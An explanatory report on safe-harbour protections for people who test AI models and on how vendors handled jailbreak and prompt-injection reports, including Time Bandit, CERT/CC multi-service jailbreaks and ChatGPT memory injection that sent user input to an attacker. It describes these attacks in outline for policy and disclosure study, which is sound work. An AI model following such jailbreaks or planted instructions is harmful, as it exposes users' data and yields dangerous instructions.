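No prosecution or lawsuit over good-faith testing of an AI model appears to be publicly known. This may partly be because AI companies can close a tester's account, which is cheaper than suing. It could also reflect what most testers do. Someone who writes a jailbreak usually types into their own account, through the company's interface, and gets back text the model generated, which is very different from opening a database of shoppers.

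Other AI flaws more closely resemble the older cases. If a chatbot revealed another customer's conversations, a tester in Germany who saved a few as proof would face much the same question as the Modern Solution contractor. The Boston dispute over "transmission" could also recur. The second judge distinguished between talking about an attack and sending code to a computer, but a published jailbreak both describes the attack and supplies the text that anyone can paste into the model to carry it out. His ruling concerned only a temporary order, so another court would be free to disagree.

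## Safe-harbour promises and whom they protect

Prosecutors can announce that they won't charge people who test systems in good faith, legislatures can write an exception into the law, and companies can promise not to sue or call the police. Most of these protections depend on what the tester does, but some also depend on who the tester is. A promise not to go to court doesn't stop a company from closing the tester's account.

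### US prosecutors and copyright law

Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline hacking cases where the evidence shows good-faith security research. The department's manual for prosecutors (*9-48.000*) defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. The definition doesn't mention an employer, a degree or an invitation. It excludes anyone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner. The department's announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, warns that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

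Prosecutors decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and they must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone. But a defendant can't enforce the policy in court, and it doesn't prevent civil suits under the same Act, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) points out. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts still advised researchers to be cautious.

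The policy probably wouldn't have changed any of the three US cases in which people tested without permission. The Boston transit authority brought a civil suit against the MIT students, and the Missouri governor relied on state law, which federal policy doesn't control. Andrew Auernheimer did face federal prosecutors, but he had discussed destroying evidence, so he would have struggled to show good faith.

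The policy covers security flaws, so research into a chatbot's flattery may fall outside it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". People who test chatbots may find another part of the policy matters more to them, which bars prosecutors from bringing a case solely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account therefore has little to fear from federal prosecutors unless the company has sent a clear letter telling them to stop, after which the department treats further access as unauthorised.

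Copyright law poses a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A chatbot's filters might count as such a measure. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. In a statement listed in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to make the proposed exemption also cover AI safety research.

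In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who rules on exemptions from section 1201 every three years, refused to grant one to the researchers. The Copyright Office had advised that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles they described, because those came from companies' control over their own platforms, where a company can close an account without a copyright claim.

### Portugal's exception and Britain's plan

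A statute gives testers firmer protection than a policy does, because courts have to apply it. Portugal published one in December 2025, and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) reports that unauthorised access and interception of data can go unpunished if the person acted solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security. The conditions include telling the national cybersecurity centre immediately, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. A similar Belgian law, in force since 2023, also requires testers to notify the national centre and to do no more than they need to prove the flaw.

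Germany's justice ministry published a draft exception in November 2024, but it had not become law by September 2025, when the Modern Solution contractor's last challenge failed.

In Britain, security minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025 to protect people who responsibly find and report flaws, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. The following May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a much narrower plan, based on unnamed sources whom the government had briefed. To use the new defence in court, a tester would have to:

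- be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold in an industry of nearly 70,000;
- do the work personally, without directing anyone else;
- only scan systems that face the internet;
- stop as soon as a vulnerability appears, before confirming that it is real.

This plan bases protection on an unusually narrow kind of status, accreditation. A famous professor without it would be no better off than an unaccredited student. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, said that tying protection to roles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The ban on confirming a flaw would probably hurt unknown reporters most, since system owners are less likely to believe them without proof.

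Personal connections already provide some informal protection in Britain. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A student is unlikely to know a senior officer, and industry groups told The Record that a business cannot be run on such assurances.

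The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The planned reform also includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could let authorities restrict people they consider a threat before they have enough evidence to prosecute. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that police expect the orders in late 2027 or early 2028 and want them partly because existing powers don't cover suspects under 18. A teenager who tests systems without accreditation could not use the new defence and might face an order if police mistook the testing for an attack.

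### The 2024 proposal for AI companies

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues, compared the rules of seven AI companies in March 2024 but did not include xAI.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Researcher-access programme | Appeals process for suspended accounts | Suspensions known to Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
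| Anthropic | Security research only; company judges good faith | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only; company judges good faith | Yes | None found | None reported |
| Google | None listed | No | None found | None reported |
| Cohere | Stress testing allowed, without an explicit legal promise | Yes | None found | None reported |
| Inflection | None listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None listed | No | Yes | Yes |

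Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Either company could therefore withdraw protection from a tester whose finding it disliked. According to the Knight Institute's version of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to cover model safety after reading a draft. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Princeton helped write the paper, and it is hard to know whether the same suggestion from an unknown user would have had any effect.

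Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. Reid Southen, an artist and an author of the paper, found that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or explanation. It gave suspended users no refund, which could cost them hundreds of dollars, and blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

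Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether companies suspended students more readily than professors, or whether some of those suspended had broken reasonable rules. The paper's evidence of favouritism comes from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues. They had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes, while applicants without connections might never receive a reply. The paper also offers an innocent explanation, that companies had assigned too few staff to a backlog of applications.

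Researchers may fear losing their accounts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that they might also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. This worry would presumably affect a student looking for work more than a professor with a permanent post.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises. Under the first, a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue good-faith testers, including under the DMCA, and would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would set aside any terms of service prohibiting the research, and would vouch for the tester's good faith if somebody else sued. The promise would cover testing for every kind of output that the company's usage policy prohibits, as well as for security flaws. In return, testers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the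 details confidential for 90 days, and stop as soon as they saw other people's data. Testers could defend their conduct in court, so the company wouldn't be the only judge of good faith.

The *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts, and the paper suggests two ways to run it. Under advance approval, companies would let universities, non-profit organisations or a US government research programme choose testers and give them access keys. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. Under an appeals process, a company would publish its criteria, explain each suspension and reinstate people whose research turned out to be in good faith.

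Advance approval would make it harder for a company to favour researchers it likes, but would make affiliation more important. A professor could get a key from their university. A student could get one only if the university gave keys to students, and someone with no institution would have nobody to ask. The appeals process would be open to anyone with an account, so it fits better with the paper's argument that a safe harbour should depend on conduct rather than on who gets access.

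### Company promises since 2024

No major developer had adopted comprehensive protection for outside evaluators by February 2025, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). The paper shares several authors with the 2024 proposal, so it isn't an independent check.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic still tightly controlled outside testing in early 2026. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network, a group of outside testers, from people who apply. It decides which tests to commission and who does them, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate application process covers research into safety and misuse. Such programmes can give researchers deeper access and free credits, which a promise not to sue doesn't. But they are a poor substitute for a safe harbour, because the company chooses both the testers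 and the questions. They also can't help a non-member who has already found a flaw.

Anthropic's disclosure policy is open to people the company hasn't selected. They must test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do only the minimum needed to prove it. They mustn't tell anyone else about the flaw without notice from the company, although Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. These terms describe conduct, so a student can meet them as well as a professor can. Because the terms focus on vulnerabilities, it is unclear whether they protect someone who repeatedly provokes a model into lying.

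HackerOne tried to close this gap on 20 January 2026 with a standard promise for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. It covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past a model's safety measures. HackerOne (2026) lists three commitments:

- the company won't take legal action over good-faith AI research;
- it will grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
- it will support researchers if third parties make claims against them.

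The list doesn't include keeping accounts open. The promise also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it doesn't widen the programme's scope. New HackerOne programmes include the older safe harbour for traditional security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the promise.

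HackerOne's guidance says that companies should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. This is better than leaving the decision to the company's "sole discretion", but the guidance doesn't specify who settles the dispute. A professor whose university has lawyers can argue about common practice for months, while a student may have to accept the company's view.

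### A professor, a student and an accidental user

The promises differ most in whom they accept and who judges good faith.

| Protection | Who qualifies | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Anyone doing good-faith security research | Federal prosecutors |
| Portugal's law | Anyone who tests solely to improve security and meets its conditions | Prosecutors and courts |
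| Britain's plan, as reported in May 2026 | Accredited British nationals | Courts |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone testing an adopting company's AI in good faith | The company and the tester |
| OpenAI's red-team network | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI |

Suppose a professor and a student each begin a week-long test of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. They use the same prompts and save the same records. The Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's promise apply equally to both, but the professor is more likely to get into an access programme, to know someone who can restore a suspended account, and to have a second account through a laboratory. If the company suspends both of them on the third day, the professor may finish the test and the student may not. The company would then receive only the professor's report and would have no record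 that the student's was lost.

The third person is a customer who asks a chatbot about a delivery and sees part of a stranger's conversation. The customer wasn't testing anything, so the Justice Department's definition of research doesn't cover them. They don't need that protection yet, because the department requires proof that a defendant knowingly accessed something off limits. But if they repeat the question to check whether the leak is real, they are deliberately looking for other people's data, probably without having read any disclosure policy. Keeping screenshots as proof would also break the 2024 proposal's rules for researchers, which require testers to stop, report at once and delete all copies.

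Some promises allow for people like this. GitHub says it will not sue, press for prosecution or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. HackerOne recommends that protection apply by default, without testers having to accept any terms first. A short notice beside a chatbot's feedback button could help such customers more than a long legal page. It could, for instance, tell them to send one example and not to try again.

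### Misuse disguised as research

Companies have a good reason to set conditions. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be testing whether the chatbot will provide them, and their prompts may look identical to a researcher's. The British government similarly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover.

Longpre and colleagues reply that conduct can separate the two groups. Researchers must report the flaw, keep it confidential for the agreed time and do no harm, or they lose the protection. Malicious use would remain illegal. According to The Record, industry representatives add that no country with less restrictive laws has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. This is weak support, because the representatives want the law changed and count Germany among the less restrictive countries despite the Modern Solution conviction.

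The reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A company can see what a tester does with a finding before deciding whether to sue, but if it waits that long to suspend an account, a malicious user may already have the instructions. So a company might use affiliation as evidence, much as a triager uses a reporter's record.

Suppose 1,000 accounts ask a chatbot for a nerve-agent recipe in one month, and 50 of them belong to honest testers, 20 of whom work at universities. If the company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher from suspension, it would protect all 50 testers, along with any of the other 950 users who were willing to lie. If it exempted only verified university staff, it would protect 20 testers and suspend 30. It could then restore many of those 30 on appeal, regardless of affiliation, if they showed a consistent method and a report they had already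 sent. Reviewers would still make mistakes, because some malicious users would fake these records.

Checking credentials is much harder to justify for less dangerous flaws. If a tester makes a chatbot flatter users or invent a court case, the output gives a malicious user almost nothing. A company could let anyone test for such flaws without suspending their accounts, and still require advance approval for research into weapons or serious cyberattacks.

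### Whether safe harbours bring in more reports

Most of the evidence that safe harbours lead to more reports is about what researchers fear. In a study by Akgul and colleagues, bug hunters gave mixed answers about how much legal risk mattered to them. HackerOne predicts "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes" from its AI safe harbour but gives no figures, and it is promoting its own product.

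HackerOne could test the prediction, because companies adopt the AI promise at different times. It would need to compare the change in reports at adopters with the change at similar companies that haven't adopted the promise, since AI tools have increased reports almost everywhere. Suppose adopters' reports of AI flaws rise from 40 to 60 a month, while reports to the other companies rise from 40 to 55. Only five of the adopters' 20 extra reports could then be due to the promise. Even those five might have another cause if the adopters also widened their scope or raised their bounties in the month they adopted it.

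If companies counted first-time reporters separately, they could see whether a safe-harbour promise encourages people without a reputation to report flaws, or mainly reassures veterans who would have reported anyway. They would also need to count how many reported flaws they fix, because if a programme already receives more reports than it can read, a safe harbour could bring in more reports from students and leave them at the bottom of the queue.

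## Jailbreaks reported by individuals, and reports by well-known academics

A safe harbour can protect someone who tests a model, but it doesn't ensure that the company reads their report. In late 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance researcher, found a jailbreak called "Time Bandit" that made OpenAI's ChatGPT give instructions for weapons and malware, and he struggled for weeks to tell the company. Being unknown to OpenAI may not fully explain his difficulty, because an established security firm got much the same treatment that December, and two Cambridge academics had very mixed success with their own reports.

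### Time Bandit

Most of the early events in this timeline are as Kuszmar described them to BleepingComputer, a security news site. Its article also appears as Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. The last two dates come from the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025).

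| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Kuszmar finds the jailbreak while studying how ChatGPT makes decisions |
| Soon afterwards | He contacts OpenAI but can't reach anyone, and gets a referral to Bugcrowd, which hosts its bug bounty. He declines because he thinks the flaw is too sensitive to share with a third party |
| Before the referral to CERT/CC | He contacts the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other government agencies, and gets no help |
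| December | BleepingComputer contacts OpenAI on his behalf and gets no reply. It refers him to CERT/CC |
| 16 December | CERT/CC notifies OpenAI |
| 30 January 2025 | CERT/CC publishes its notice, with a statement from OpenAI thanking him |

Kuszmar's referral to Bugcrowd may have been routine rather than a judgement about him, since the well-known security company Tenable got the same referral. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. A week later, OpenAI asked for the technical details of Tenable's "support ticket", and Tenable had to explain that it was trying to report a vulnerability.

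Because Kuszmar turned down Bugcrowd, nobody knows how its triagers would have treated his report. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* notes that OpenAI's bounty excluded jailbreaks, so they might have closed the report whoever sent it. OpenAI has also published an email address for reporting flaws directly. If that address was already public in November 2024, not knowing about it may have hindered Kuszmar more than his reputation did.

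OpenAI also may not have fixed the flaw by the time CERT/CC published it. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated this vulnerability", but OpenAI itself was vaguer. It thanked the reporter and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust. SC Media reported that BleepingComputer could still use the jailbreak that morning. ChatGPT deleted the prompts but answered them anyway, and CERT/CC had seen the same in its own tests.

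"Mitigated" and "still works" can both be true if OpenAI had made the jailbreak harder to use without stopping it. OpenAI told BleepingComputer that it was still making improvements but couldn't commit to a date for a full fix. The CERT Coordination Center revised its notice in July 2026 and kept the word "mitigated", but added no evidence that the jailbreak had stopped working.

### Two more jailbreaks, on up to eight services

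On 25 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published two more jailbreaks, one from Kuszmar and one from Jacob Liddle. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Kuszmar's worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service, and that Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on every service.

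| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement listed by CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | No |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | No entry |

DeepSeek, the only company with a listed statement, thanked the reporters but disputed part of their findings. It said that the confidential settings its chatbot seemed to reveal were hallucinations, and that the problem was a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a fault in the system's architecture. It promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, although the same notice names DeepSeek among the affected services.

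The other six companies may still have responded to the report. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had sent statements and changed their services, which is hard to reconcile with its own table. The Time Bandit notice has a similar contradiction, since it quotes an OpenAI spokesperson but lists no statement from OpenAI. The table is therefore good evidence of when CERT/CC notified each company, but poor evidence of who replied and no evidence of who fixed anything.

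This is close to the experiment of sending one person's report to several companies. Completing it would have required running both jailbreaks on all eight services before the notifications and again a few months later. The results would have shown which companies acted, though a service might also have improved because its developer released a new model.

It isn't clear whether Liddle was a student. In a machine-readable version of the notice, the CERT Coordination Center lists a Houghton University email address for him, which suggests a link to the university, but staff and sometimes graduates have such addresses too. Even if he was a student, the case wouldn't show how companies treat students' reports, because CERT/CC handled his jailbreak and Kuszmar's together, with one notification date for each vendor.

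### What CERT/CC added

CERT/CC gave Kuszmar a way to reach OpenAI. It notifies companies through VINCE, an online system where they can also discuss a flaw with the reporter and each other. BleepingComputer is well known in the security industry, but it got no answer to its query in December, perhaps because the query never reached anyone who handled security reports. This suggests knowing where to send a report mattered more than the sender's fame.

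A deadline probably helped too. CERT/CC's normal policy is to publish 45 days after a report, whether or not a fix exists, and the Time Bandit notice appeared 45 days after CERT/CC contacted OpenAI. BleepingComputer, which had received no reply in December, got a statement from OpenAI around the time of publication, when the company knew the flaw would become public regardless of what it did.

An individual can also set a deadline, but the company may react to it differently. The Maltese students gave FreeHour three months, and the company reported them to the police. A deadline from a government-funded body looks like routine procedure rather than a threat. A reporter's status may therefore matter because it makes a deadline acceptable, even if it doesn't make the report more believable.

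CERT/CC also reproduced Time Bandit several times in a row. The results would have settled any doubt that Kuszmar's prompts worked, but CERT/CC didn't say when it ran the tests, so OpenAI may have responded before seeing them.

CERT/CC's official backing is a weaker explanation, because Kuszmar had already contacted CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC, without success. CISA has more authority than CERT/CC, but CERT/CC had the procedure for passing on such a report.

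In the second case, seven companies heard from the same coordinator, and only one has a listed statement. Kuszmar already had a published finding by then. CERT/CC can get a report to the right people and set a publication date, but it can't make a company treat a jailbreak as urgent. It described these two jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own".

### The same Cambridge reporters, two kinds of flaw

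In 2021 Nicholas Boucher, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Ross Anderson, one of the best-known academics in computer security, reported two related sets of flaws. Trojan Source uses hidden text-direction characters to make a program look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer runs something else. Bad Characters uses similar tricks to mislead software that processes language, such as translation tools and filters for hate speech. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson treated the responses to Trojan Source as a natural experiment, because the same flaw affected many organisations at once.

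Academic standing did not get many of the Trojan Source reports past triage. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) recounts sending a two-page summary of the flaw to 13 organisations, five of which used HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The platforms often replied within hours but quickly closed many of the reports as harmless. An engineer later explained that triagers work from a scope set by each client, so they tend to dismiss a new kind of flaw that nobody thought to include.

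Boucher and Anderson got around this by using the platform's discussion board to ask that a full-time employee of the client company look at the report. The employee usually agreed it was relevant. Some companies with their own reporting systems also stalled or ignored the researchers, who then wrote to people they already knew there. This usually led to progress.

An unknown student could copy the first tactic but not the second. The academics' contacts gave them a second chance after a rejection, even though the triagers who first read their reports had not favoured them. A study that recorded only the first decision would miss this advantage.

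A CVE number can also attract attention to a report. On 18 October 2021, Boucher and Anderson asked MITRE, the organisation behind the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, for two CVE numbers and received them the same day. When they added the numbers to their existing reports, they noticed "a clear increase in attention". Yet MITRE does not appear to check whether a submission describes a real vulnerability, so the numbers added almost no information about the flaw. Anyone can request a CVE number, so a little-known reporter can use one in place of a reputation, at least until recipients realise how easy it is to get.

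CERT/CC accepted the researchers' case on the day they asked for help, and it brought the number of organisations with advance notice to 19. But companies typically don't pay bounties for flaws reported through CERT/CC. Boucher and Anderson had already reported to several bounty programmes, and five paid them a total of $11,232, including two that had first refused. A researcher who needs the income has a reason to approach paying companies one by one and leave everyone else uninformed. Kuszmar gave up little by going through CERT/CC, because OpenAI's bounty excluded jailbreaks.

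Bad Characters had a much cooler reception.

| | Trojan Source | Bad Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 19 suppliers of software development tools | 4 suppliers of large language-processing systems |
| Channel | Bounty platforms, company forms, email and CERT/CC | Contacts at the companies |
| Press coverage | Wide | Much less |
| Response | Most development teams took action, some after prodding | Google partly fixed its translation tool; Microsoft later began work on a fix |

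*The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, gives the numbers of suppliers and an early account of their responses. Boucher found that more than two years after the companies first heard about Bad Characters, they had changed almost nothing apart from Google's update, which still left Google Translate vulnerable to the text-direction trick.

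The reporters' status can't explain the difference, because the same people reported both Bad Characters and Trojan Source. But the type of flaw, the reporting channel and the press coverage all differed between the two cases, so their effects can't be separated. Boucher and Anderson assumed Bad Characters would be out of scope for bounty programmes, so they didn't submit it to any. Companies may also have acted on Trojan Source because they knew it would become public on 1 November 2021, 99 days after the first report.

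Boucher suggests several reasons why the type of flaw may have mattered. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and data scientists are less used to sending out urgent fixes than programmers are. A company's security staff and its language-processing staff may also each expect the other to deal with the problem. Even if a friendly insider passes on a report, someone still has to be responsible for fixing the flaw. These obstacles would explain why contacts helped with Trojan Source but achieved so little with Bad Characters.

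Four suppliers are a very small sample, though. Suppose 15 of the 19 toolmakers and one of the four makers of language systems acted. A random choice of 16 of the 23 would still include at most one of those four about 7 per cent of the time. The systems also predate today's chatbots, so the case is weak evidence of how the same companies would respond now.

Even toolmakers who received the same summary from the same people made different decisions. The team behind the Rust programming language was eager to add a warning. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because the trick works on human reviewers rather than on Java itself. The team behind the Julia language had no advance notice and added its defence after the flaw became public. Boucher and Anderson hadn't known to contact that team, so publicity reached it when their standing could not have.

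### ChatGPT's memory: what changed between May and September

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had been reporting flaws to OpenAI for a year when it turned one of his reports away. In April 2023 he had shown that an attacker could steal data from ChatGPT by getting it to load an image from the attacker's server. OpenAI partly fixed this in December 2023, but only in the web version. The rest of the story also comes from his own timeline, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*:

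- In May 2024 he reported that a malicious website could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which would affect the user's later conversations. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security.
- In June he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac computers send everything the user typed to an attacker.
- In September OpenAI fixed the app, and he presented the attack at a conference on the 20th.

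Rehberger had almost the same record in June as in May, but in June he combined the memory flaw with the older image trick, which turned false memories into continuous theft of private data. Any security team would recognise that as a breach, whereas the first report was about false information in the model's memory.

OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app, but it did not reverse its first decision, and a website could still plant false memories after the fix. Rehberger had objected in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* that such memories clearly damaged the integrity of the user's stored data. His second report succeeded because it described a flaw that OpenAI was willing to treat as a security problem.

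Press attention probably did not prompt the fix. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), for example, appeared afterwards. The approaching conference may have acted as a deadline, and Rehberger's blog had already publicised the memory flaw. His experience clearly helped him build the demonstration, because he knew about the image trick from his own earlier research. A newcomer would have been less likely to build it, but might have got the same result with it.

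A more recent case also began with a rejection. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information. Uzonyi, who runs a programming school and does independent security research, reported this through Bugcrowd. The reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible", and Bugcrowd's log marks a follow-up as a duplicate. OpenAI reopened the case after a wider internal review found a technical problem that occurred only in narrow conditions. The company fixed the problem, rated the report critical and paid $2,000.

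This is Uzonyi's own account, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the information was real or belonged to another user. Uzonyi had gained no status between the rejection and the payment, but OpenAI had looked further into its own systems, which no outsider could do.

Reports of leaked data are unusually hard to judge from the text alone, because a chatbot can invent a convincing patient record. DeepSeek made the same argument when it dismissed the settings its chatbot seemed to reveal. A triager who can't tell a leak from an invention may rely on the reporter's reputation, although there is no evidence that this happened to Uzonyi. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to the company's logs check such reports before anyone closes them. That would help unknown reporters most, since they would no longer depend on being believed.

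### A jailbreak report that reached the White House

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got around its safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration learned of the flaw partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

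Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor. Every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

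Kuszmar had told US agencies about instructions for weapons and got no help, while Amazon's report about a technique that Anthropic considers minor led to the suspension of two models worldwide. The difference can't all be attributed to status, because by 2026 governments were far more worried about AI models that could hack, and Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor. But a freelancer can't get the White House on the phone, and that lack of access probably explains part of the difference.

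David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. If he is right, Amazon's report did not get a fix until the government intervened, even though Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. Kahn notes that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

The same episode shows that a reputation can count against someone. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the behaviour was valuable to people defending software and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that choosing her had made matters worse. Anyone could check her technical argument, and about 100 security professionals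 signed a letter calling for an end to the controls.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating such jailbreaks that takes the reporter into account. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and a jailbreak "kept confidential by a trusted reporter" can score zero on it. Anthropic might give the same jailbreak a higher score if a stranger reported it, because it couldn't be sure the stranger would keep quiet. Being trusted could therefore make a report less urgent on this measure, unlike in a bounty programme's queue.

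## What AI companies' reporting programmes accept, and from whom

Few AI companies promise to accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and recorded which flaws they accepted. A company can reject a report because of its subject before a triager looks at who sent it. But rules about subject can still exclude some kinds of people more than others, and the programmes that pay for jailbreaks often choose who may take part.

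### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting policy by searching bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to list their security contacts, and then checked the company's own site. They found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, at 96 of the 264 companies (36 per cent). They may have missed a few reporting channels, but they point out that someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

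About 40 per cent of the companies paid for valid reports, and another 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address or something similar. Only 8 per cent of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms.

Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies, so the acceptance rates for particular flaws are based on small numbers. In the table, *prompt injection* means planting instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and a *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

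| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Accepted, where mentioned | Accepted, out of all 264 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% | 1.1% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% | 0.4% |

Piao and colleagues also give 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, but the figures above are calculated from their counts. Those in the last column are calculated as if each acceptance came from a different company. They are also minimums, because 115 companies had a channel but said nothing about AI flaws, and some of them accept such reports anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run any code, although its policy didn't mention AI.

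Companies were much more consistent about flaws that would count as security problems in any software. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, and all eight that mentioned flaws in authorisation (the rules on what each user may do) accepted reports of those.

Eight companies excluded some AI flaws because the reporter could show too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the problem reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult its user, but a poor reason to ignore one that produces instructions for a weapon, since the victims would be people outside the session.

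### How a rule about flaws sorts people

When groups report different kinds of flaw, a scope rule can widen the gap between their acceptance rates. Suppose a company accepts only reports of security holes. Ordinary users send it 500 reports, 50 of them about security holes, and professionals send 100, of which 90 are. In both groups, the remaining reports are about harmful output, and half the reports of each type are valid. If the company accepts every valid report of a security hole, it accepts 5% of the users' reports and 45% of the professionals'. If it also accepted valid reports of harmful output, the rate would be 50% for both groups.

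The company will accept 5 per cent of the users' reports and 45 per cent of the professionals'. If it then widens its programme's scope to include harmful output, it will accept half of each group's reports.

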